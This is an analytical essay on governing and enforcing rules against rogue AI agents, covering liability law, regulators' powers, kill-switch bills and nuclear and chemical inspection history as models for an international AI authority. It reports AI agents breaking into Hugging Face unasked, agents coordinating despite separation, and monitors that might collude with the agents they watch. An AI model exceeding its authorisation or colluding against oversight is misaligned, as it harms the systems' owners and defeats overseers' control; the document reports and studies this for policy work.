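The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents that attacked Hugging Face to do so, and the company learned of the attack only after it was over.

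Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University and a former Justice Department official, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the published accounts of the intrusion would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Replacing an employee with an AI agent makes such a difference because a company has no mind of its own. American courts generally attribute to it the acts and intentions of employees who break the law in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so however purposeful its behaviour looks, the law recognises no intention in it that a court could attribute to the company.

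Lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors can overcome this. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, raised the question of companies' legal exposure within days of Anthropic's disclosure. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, thinks only the first company could say that it did not know its agents could do such things, and that no company can say so after a second, third or fourth incident.

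Kajunju's argument is persuasive about what companies should expect, but it may not prove the intent that the statute requires. A developer can know that its agents sometimes break out of tests without knowing that one of them is inside a particular company's systems. Similarly, a man whose dog has bitten three people knows that it may bite again. That is a good reason to hold him responsible for the fourth bite, but he did not intend it. Knowledge of a general danger fits recklessness or negligence better than intent.

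Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a new Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It covers anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block offending operators and developers, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Prosecutors would not need to find intent in the software, but courts would have to decide what precautions are reasonable.

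Civil liability depends less on anyone's state of mind. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else caused it. Meta, for instance, could cite its contractor's mistake.

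Strict liability would make developers pay for the damage even if they had been careful, as product liability law sometimes does with dangerous products. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* argues that this could shift the burden to those who control the safeguards and hold the evidence. It also mentions obstacles, since courts would have to decide whether an agent is a product or a service and what counts as a defect in a system designed to act on its own. Strict liability would help a company such as Hugging Face recover its costs, but it would not give anyone the power to stop an agent.

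### Tools or actors

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to describing AI agents as independent actors that have broken loose. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson sees such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson compares an agent to a tool and argues that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He thinks existing consumer protection law should be tried before Congress passes new laws.

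His conclusion is sound, but the comparison is weaker, because nobody told the July agents to break into Hugging Face. A better comparison may be a contractor who leaves a digger running on a slope. If it rolls into a house, he is responsible even though he didn't intend it, because he chose the machine and should have secured it. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, can cover a case like this without proof that anyone intended a crime. The FTC might argue that a developer acted unfairly by failing to contain an agent that could foreseeably cause harm, or deceptively by exaggerating its safeguards.

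Ferguson was more cautious two years earlier, when he was an FTC commissioner. He dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, because he did not think a developer should be penalised for what other people might do with a general tool. The FTC cancelled the settlement after he became chairman. The two positions are compatible because the harm in Rytr's case was hypothetical and would have come from its customers, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself and the intrusion did happen.

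The criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli takes almost the opposite view of agents in *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), arguing that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool and recognise agents as having a kind of agency, with computational, social and legal aspects. He is mostly concerned with interactions between agents, because a group of them can produce behaviour that nobody programmed. He asks whether theories of human crime can explain such behaviour, and how it might change policing.

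Campedelli distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect of a system, from rule-breaking and from the narrower set of acts that are crimes. The distinction is useful for an investigator because agents that start sending each other unexpected messages may have broken no law, but the messages may be the best warning of what comes next. In July, such messages began three days before the attack.

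An authority can accept both Campedelli's account of how agents behave and Ferguson's view of who should answer for it. Investigators need to understand that agents can divide up work and recruit each other, as gang members do, or they will look for a single faulty program. A court, however, needs a defendant who can pay or who can change the system.

Identification would help to find that defendant. If each agent had to carry a registered identity, as a car carries a number plate, the owner of a website could see whose agent had visited it and whom to call. The technical work that the International Telecommunication Union has begun could make this possible. Registration would be most useful for agents that go too far while doing an ordinary job, such as the one on the Australian portal. Like the number plate on a stolen car, it would be less useful for identifying who is behind an agent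 that gets in with someone else's credentials.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems because agents act too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise in detail (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A monitoring system can read every message as it arrives and pause an agent within seconds, while a government inspector may take days to learn that anything is wrong.

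A monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches may have the same faults, and it might cooperate with them, as hundreds of agents did with each other in July even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. It would probably be safer to use a different model whose only channel to the agents is their records. That model could pause an agent, but a person would decide whether to restart it, so its role would be more limited than a police officer's.

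### Powers on paper and in use

Public bodies differ widely in what they can make an AI company do. The table covers several existing bodies and one that would gain new powers under a bill.

| Body | Compel information | Halt a system | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for the European Commission | Yes, and it can evaluate a model itself | Yes; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Law; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
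| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes, including testimony | Through an order after a hearing, or a court | Usually only after a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule | Law; industry inquiry under way |
| US Department of Homeland Security, under the AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, incident reports | Yes, by ordering a shutdown or limits on use | Up to $20 million per violation | Bill |
| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Only through a court | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, if a court agrees | Law; subpoena served in September 2026 |
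| New York, under the RAISE Act | Yes, incident reports and other disclosures | Not by its own order | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Law; in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois attorney general, under general consumer fraud law | Yes, by subpoena | Only through a court | A court can impose up to $50,000, or that much per violation if there was intent to defraud | Law; not specific to AI |
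| UK AI Security Institute | No; companies cooperate by agreement | No | No | Operating without statutory powers |

The EU has the fullest set of powers, but they mostly cover models already on the European market, which leaves out unreleased prototypes like the one that led the July attack. California's SB 53 reaches further inside the company, because it also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. But to stop a test, California would have to persuade a judge, as it would with most other businesses.

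The fines can be small compared with what a developer gains by breaking a rule. A developer that gained $200 million this way, as in the earlier example of deterrence, could pay the bill's maximum fine of $20 million nine times and still profit. For the American bodies in the table, the power to demand documents or take a company to court may therefore matter more than the fine.

Voluntary promises can also give the FTC grounds to act. Leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls at the White House in September. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed its "morally binding" promises as unenforceable, but Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can act if companies break such commitments. It would probably do so on the grounds that a false public promise may deceive consumers, so it would be punishing the misleading statement rather than the unsafe test.

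The newest federal body, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he announced in October under his national intelligence chief, coordinates the government's work on AI and reports on it. Coordination could help when the FTC, the Justice Department and the Pentagon each have only some of the relevant information. But if a company refused to stop a dangerous test, forcing it to stop would still fall to whichever agency had the legal power to do so.

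The British institute has learned a good deal without any power to compel. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute could publish these findings and tell the developers, but it could not order a developer to delay a release.

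Schwab and colleagues examined the rules, as of 30 July 2026, in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Almost every body that evaluates models in these jurisdictions had been set up without power to act on what it found. Only 22% of the provisions they examined were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

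These governments also prohibit uses of AI nearly four times as often as they prohibit capabilities, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone misuses a system. This is partly because a country with no frontier developer has no laboratory to inspect, and can usually do no more about a foreign model than keep it out of its own market. Such a country could still let its evaluators recommend a suspension to a regulator that already has legal powers, which would be easier than creating a new authority.

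### Orders to stop

A bill in the US Congress would make it easier to stop an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, from representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down a dangerous model or limit how much people use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Companies would also have to keep the means to shut a model down in working order, and in August Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has taken the much smaller step of ordering research into a kill switch.

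A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September goes much further than the Kill Switch Act. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had established safety rules. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official could stop a particular model in an emergency but would have to justify doing so. The Sanders–Casar bill would make all companies developing advanced AI wait for the rules, even if nobody had found anything wrong with their models.

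A kill switch works best on a model that runs only on its developer's computers. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and an order to the developer would not stop those copies. A kill switch also works only if someone realizes in time that there is something to stop. In July, OpenAI did not realize in time.

The US government has already brought about a shutdown without a kill switch law. In June 2026, a federal directive led Anthropic to disable two of its models for everyone for 18 days. The police comparison is weak here because police can usually arrest a suspect without restricting other people.

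An order to stop an AI model is hard to limit to particular users. One model may serve millions of people, and a company can cut off a particular group only if it can reliably tell who belongs to it. If it can't, and the penalty for letting the wrong person through is severe, the safest way to obey is to switch the model off for everyone. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes then loses access along with the people the government was worried about. If companies could identify users better, orders could be more precise, but companies would have to collect more information about everyone.

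Speed also makes review difficult. A contested lawsuit often takes months, so suing afterwards does little to help a company or its customers when a suspension lasts 18 days. Under the EU's rules for fines, the Commission must tell a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. An emergency halt, unlike a fine, cannot wait for a full hearing, but the law could make it expire after a few days unless a judge who had seen the evidence agreed to extend it.

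## International enforcement before AI

A government can make a company switch off a model because it has courts and police to enforce the order. No comparable force exists to make a government obey. Governments have rarely come as close to proposing one as the United States did in 1946, when it called for an international body to control nuclear energy, with penalties for any country that broke the rules.

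### Owning the danger instead of inspecting it

The proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, deputy to the US secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. A group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer finished writing the committee's plan in March 1946.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, argued that inspection alone could not enforce a ban on nuclear weapons. If countries kept their own uranium mines and merely promised to use the uranium peacefully, inspectors would have to find misuse hidden inside lawful work. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that could make bomb material. Anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever the uranium was for. Similarly,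 a tax officer who finds an illegal distillery does not have to prove what its owner meant to do with the alcohol.

Countries could still run small research reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority. Its scientists would visit as colleagues as well as inspectors, and the consultants expected them to learn more that way than from formal inspections. The Authority would also study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if some other material became dangerous.

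The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the scheme collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil. The Authority was thus meant to give a clear and early warning, after which governments would have to protect themselves.

The consultants wrongly assumed that the Authority could "denature" the leased fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible. The licensed reactors would therefore have needed closer inspection than the consultants planned.

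### Punishment without a veto

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the international authority proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but added automatic penalties, which went much further than the report, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

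In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked for fixed penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing the Authority's property
- wilfully interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its licence

The UN Security Council could already punish states, but each of its five permanent members could veto a decision. Baruch wanted an exception for nuclear offences: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He thought there would be too little time for a long debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

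The audience responded warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reports that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Several prominent Americans thought the clause was pointless. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, without the Council's permission. He also argued that abolishing the veto would not make a war against a great power any easier to win.

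Wallace was probably right about the great powers. But the veto can matter a great deal when the offender is a smaller country with a powerful ally, as it later did with North Korea and Syria.

### The Soviet answer

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that began with disarmament instead of control. The table compares the three plans.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
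|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| Who punishes a breach | Governments, once they have the warning | The treaty fixes penalties that no state can veto | Each state under its own law, with the Security Council veto intact |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At the end of a series of stages | Once the system of control is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

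The Soviet plan was weak because a government that secretly built a bomb was unlikely to prosecute itself. It would be judging its own case, which was the problem that worried Locke. In October 1946, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. Stalin approved the idea in November.

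By February 1947 the disagreement over punishment was narrower than it had first appeared. The UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1947) show Gromyko agreeing that violators must not go unpunished and that the inspecting body could take some decisions by majority vote. He insisted only that the Council should decide on sanctions under its existing rules. He also complained that the American plan put off a ban on the bomb indefinitely while the United States kept making bombs, which it could use to pressure other countries.

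The second complaint was partly justified. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would have given up little in the early stages. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

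### Why the plan failed

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, says it was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

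Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to agree on international control of the atomic bomb "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The United States had brought most of its soldiers home from Europe and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion there. Many American officials also expected to keep their nuclear lead for years and felt little urgency to reach a deal. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

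Inspections were another obstacle, one that better diplomacy would not have removed. To reassure the United States, inspectors would have had to travel widely in the Soviet Union and learn where its laboratories and mines were. An enemy could have used that knowledge to bomb those sites. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Soviet leaders had some reason for this fear. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

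The Baruch Plan's failure does not prove that states could never accept an authority like the one it proposed. It is a single case, and it came at an unusually bad moment. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from the outcome alone, and mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

### The peace force of 1961

Fifteen years later the two governments agreed, on paper, to something even closer to a world police force. John McCloy, President John F. Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, negotiated joint principles in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September 1961, according to the United Nations (1961). Under these principles, each country would keep only the non-nuclear forces it needed to maintain order at home and to contribute to the UN.

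The Press' *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* (1961) quotes the enforcement clause, under which states would provide soldiers for an international peace force with agreed types of weapons. The force would allow the UN to "effectively deter or suppress any threat or use of arms" that violated its purposes. The great powers endorsed this plan, which is closer to a literal peace authority than any other they have endorsed.

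The U.S. government's *Freedom From War* (1961) argued that nations were unlikely to give up their means of self-protection without another way to stay safe, so the UN force would have to grow as national armies shrank. This is close to Hobbes's bargain, with countries in place of individuals. But the transition would have been dangerous, because halfway through, the great powers would still have been stronger than the force meant to restrain them. By the end, no country could have resisted that force, and the principles did not settle who would command it.

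The negotiators got stuck on one sentence of the American draft. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* records that Zorin accepted everything else. The sentence would have let inspectors check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, and the Soviet government regarded checks on the weapons kept as spying. Without those checks, an inspector could watch a country scrap a hundred bombers and still not know how many it had left.

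Six weeks after the two men published their principles, the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded. Governments never created the peace force.

### What governments built instead

The UN Security Council has the strongest enforcement powers of any international body. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare that a situation threatens peace, order all UN members to cut off trade with a country, and authorise military force. Each of these decisions needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

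The UN Charter calls for countries to put troops at the Security Council's disposal through standing agreements, but no government has ever concluded one, so the Council has to ask for volunteers when it wants to use force. It did so in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out.

Detection went to a separate body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957. Its role grew after they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Countries that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and must let the agency check all their nuclear material. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep theirs. Under this system, governments keep the dangerous plants and outsiders inspect them, which is close to what Oppenheimer's group had rejected.

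IAEA inspectors compare a country's records of its nuclear material with what they find, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect quickly if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency sets this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

If the inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's director, who takes it to a board of 35 governments. The board can declare the country in breach by a majority vote, and no member has a veto. It then reports the country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto punishment.

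### Iraq

During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq about twice a year and found its declared nuclear material in order. They failed to detect a secret programme in which thousands of Iraqis were working to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place on the same site they inspected, in buildings they did not normally enter. The agency was checking the accounts Iraq had given it, which left out the secret work.

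Iraq's weapons programme came to light only after the country's defeat in 1991. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, take documents and destroy equipment, and they dismantled the programme. No international inspectors have come closer to having police powers, but Iraq accepted the inspections only because it had lost the war.

In 1997 the IAEA introduced an agreement called the Additional Protocol to reduce the chance of missing another such programme. A country that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear activities and let inspectors visit places it has not declared. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. Most countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, so a government hiding nuclear activities can decline it.

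Iraq also shows that states can ignore accurate inspections when they decide to use force. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by the following March they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, without a new Security Council resolution authorising force. American investigators later confirmed the inspectors' findings, concluding that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

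### North Korea

Detection worked early in North Korea. The country admitted inspectors in 1992 and declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in one operation. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it had declared. When the inspectors asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

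The IAEA board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993. With China opposed to sanctions, the Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the country's plutonium programme for about eight years, with inspectors monitoring the freeze.

After the deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and withdrew from the treaty the next month. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The UN imposed heavy sanctions only after the test, thirteen years after the agency had raised the alarm. In 2024 Russia, by then a close partner of North Korea, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported breaches of those sanctions.

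### Iran

Iran's case is more complicated because pressure worked for a time. In 2002 an opposition group revealed two nuclear sites, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the permanent members agreed on several rounds of sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and much more intrusive inspection in return for sanctions relief.

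The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote to bring the sanctions back, but could not use its veto to block them. Baruch had tried to abolish the veto for nuclear offences, and the negotiators got part of what he wanted by changing the question the Council would vote on.

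The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly 260 kilograms of uranium-235. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, both without the UN Security Council's authorisation. In September, Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 procedure to bring back UN sanctions. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions under that procedure, but they refused to recognise them, and the sanctions still depend on countries being willing to apply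 them.

The bombing damaged plants that inspectors had been able to visit, and Iran then restricted inspections. At the end of 2025 the IAEA still could not verify the location of the enriched uranium, the material that mattered most. For a government that wants to stop a weapons programme, this loss of information is a serious drawback of acting alone.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite it, along with the nuclear inspection system, as a model for limiting AI compute. Its greatest success and one of its worst failures both occurred in Syria.

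In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia, Syria's ally, persuaded its government to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Security Council unanimously backed the plan to disarm Syria. Within a year, in the middle of a civil war, Syria had handed over its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It did so because one great power threatened force and another applied diplomatic pressure.

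The declaration was incomplete. Syrian forces kept using chlorine and used sarin again in 2017. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for several attacks, including the 2017 sarin attack, and Russia used its veto to end the team's work. The OPCW's members responded in 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify attackers itself, which was possible because no member has a veto there.

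The OPCW's new investigators also blamed the Syrian government, and in 2021 its members suspended Syria's right to vote. Neither step made the government give up what it had hidden. The government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities have since let inspectors look for the remaining weapons.

### Interpol

Officers of Interpol, the international police organisation, have no power to arrest anyone. They help the police of 196 member countries share information and circulate "red notices", which ask those police to find and hold a wanted person for possible extradition. Each country decides how to respond to a notice, and some, including the United States, do not treat it as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

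Cooperation through Interpol works fairly well for crimes such as burglary, because police in one country are usually willing to catch people wanted for them in another, but it works much worse when governments disagree about whether someone is a criminal. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters, though some governments have still used its notices to pursue their critics. Interpol could help find a person who misused an AI system and fled abroad, but it could not act against a government that broke a treaty.

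### Fewer bombs than people feared

In these nuclear and chemical cases, inspectors usually found more than anyone was willing to act on. Their detection record is still uneven, since they missed Iraq's programme before 1991 and learned of Iran's hidden sites partly from outsiders. When they knew where to look and had the right to enter, they were often correct.

Compulsion depended on the great powers and worked best when they agreed, as they did over Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013. When they were divided, a country backed by one of them could usually put up with criticism, unless another state was prepared to attack it.

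The worst fears about the spread of nuclear weapons have not come true. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

People who give inspection much of the credit argue that it makes a secret programme slower and more expensive. Iraq had to hide its work and use cumbersome methods, which gave others more time to find it. Inspection also reassures neighbours. Argentina and Brazil, which had suspected each other, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites alongside the IAEA, so neither had to build a bomb because the other might. Inspectors also confirmed that South Africa had disarmed.

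Sceptics reply that most countries never wanted a bomb. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States threatened to withdraw its support from South Korea and Taiwan unless they stopped their weapons work. The most determined countries escaped the treaty's controls, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left. On this view, countries that accept inspection tend to be those that would not have built a bomb anyway.

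That objection makes it hard to measure the effect of inspection by comparing countries inside and outside the treaty, but it does not show that the effect is small. A government that does not want a bomb today may change its mind if it suspects its neighbour of building one, and inspection can remove that suspicion. American pressure also works better with evidence of what a country is doing. Inspection has probably helped most with governments that were undecided or had something to lose, and least with those prepared to accept isolation to get a bomb.

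## Proposals for an international AI authority

An international AI authority would have to begin with the United States and China, which lead in AI. They are among the hardest governments to compel because each can veto any penalty in the UN Security Council. The table lists four proposals, starting with the least forceful.

| Proposal | Who detects | Who decides | Who acts | If a great power refuses |
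|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's technology stability board | Testers, where companies or national laws give them access | Member governments, by agreement | National regulators | The board may lose access to that country's models |
| The UN body in the joint statement of September 2026 | The body, by verifying compliance with standards | A meeting of states | Not settled | Other states can meet and criticise |
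| A draft treaty against superintelligence | Inspectors, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies | The United States and China together | The treaty's members, through sanctions and, at the extreme, by disabling data centres | Each of the two can block a ruling against itself |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Each state's spies | Each state alone | Each state alone, by sabotage | Its rivals may sabotage its AI projects |

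### A board that gives advice

Canada wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators try to prevent financial crises. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who is promoting the idea, chaired the financial board from 2011 to 2018.

The G20, a group of large economies, created the financial board in 2009 after the banking crisis. The board coordinates national authorities and the bodies that set international standards, as Erkul Dayanc (2026) explains in *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*. Members agree on recommendations and review each other's progress. Every year the board names the banks whose failure could endanger the whole system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. But the board cannot itself inspect, fine or close a bank, and its charter does not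 legally bind its members.

One merit of advice is that a board can change it quickly, whereas governments usually need years to amend a treaty. In July 2026 the financial board told banks to treat AI as "synthetic employees". By October it had withdrawn that guidance and was warning that AI agents do not reason like humans, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

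The financial board's advice matters because many of its members have legal powers over banks in their own countries. Schwab and colleagues found that few AI testing bodies have comparable powers. A board made up of these bodies could therefore agree on good advice that few members could enforce.

Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also wants the board to evaluate models before their release and check that they do what they are supposed to do. The financial board has no similar role. The new board would need access to the models, either through its members' laws or voluntarily from companies. Most of the leading companies are American, and Trump opposes regulation of this kind. Without American support, the board would probably have to depend on invitations from companies, as METR did after the July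 intrusion.

The board does not exist yet. When reporters asked Solomon on 3 December whether it would definitely go ahead, he said Canada was "working with our allies" (Global News, 2026).

Governments have found it easier to agree on a declaration. On 9 November, Canada joined one led by France, which Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also endorsed. Global News reports that the signatories intend to warn each other of serious incidents. They also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare different companies' models.

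All of this is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for technology law at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the declaration's contents but that it would never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow it up. Careful companies may be glad to publish their risk assessments anyway, but he is probably right about the companies that matter most, because the declaration has no penalty for concealing a failed test.

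President Emmanuel Macron of France has since suggested a penalty. In a message to a UN summit in Barbados, he argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, apparently the same declaration (reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). This could pressure American and Chinese companies even if their governments did not join, though it would have less effect on unreleased models. A company that expected to win the AI race might also accept losing its European customers for a while.

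### A body that checks compliance

The leaders' call, which the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026, is for more than advice. At publication, it had the support of leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, as well as the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. France and Japan later endorsed the less demanding voluntary declaration.

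The call asks companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider creating a body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

If testers found that a new American model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the body could call governments together within days, but its three tasks do not include ordering the model's developer to stop. If the governments asked the Security Council to give that order, the United States could veto it.

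Agreeing that a model has crossed a threshold could also be difficult. A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium, but a model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions it receives, so two competent teams testing the same model may reach different results. Training compute is easier to check, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders said the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies release them. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards, rapid incident reports and secure channels for sharing threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, who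 heads Anthropic, proposed systems for verification and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be easier to agree on than a limit on frontier models, but it would cover misuse and do little about loss of control.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, so that foreign inspectors would not have to enter companies. It would work much like the UN's aviation agency, which audits how well each government supervises its airlines. Members could refuse to buy AI products from an uncertified country or to sell it chips. This penalty would not require an army, and it might well work on a medium-sized economy. It would be much weaker against the United States, because the countries imposing it would cut themselves off from most of the best models.

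In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate a UN agreement on digital cooperation, recalls that some developing countries suspected AI safety rules were a way to deny them the technology, like another nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She thinks governments have since moved closer together on safety. The nuclear treaty at least promised its members help with civilian nuclear power, and an AI agency might need to offer something similar. The September call says every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

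### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

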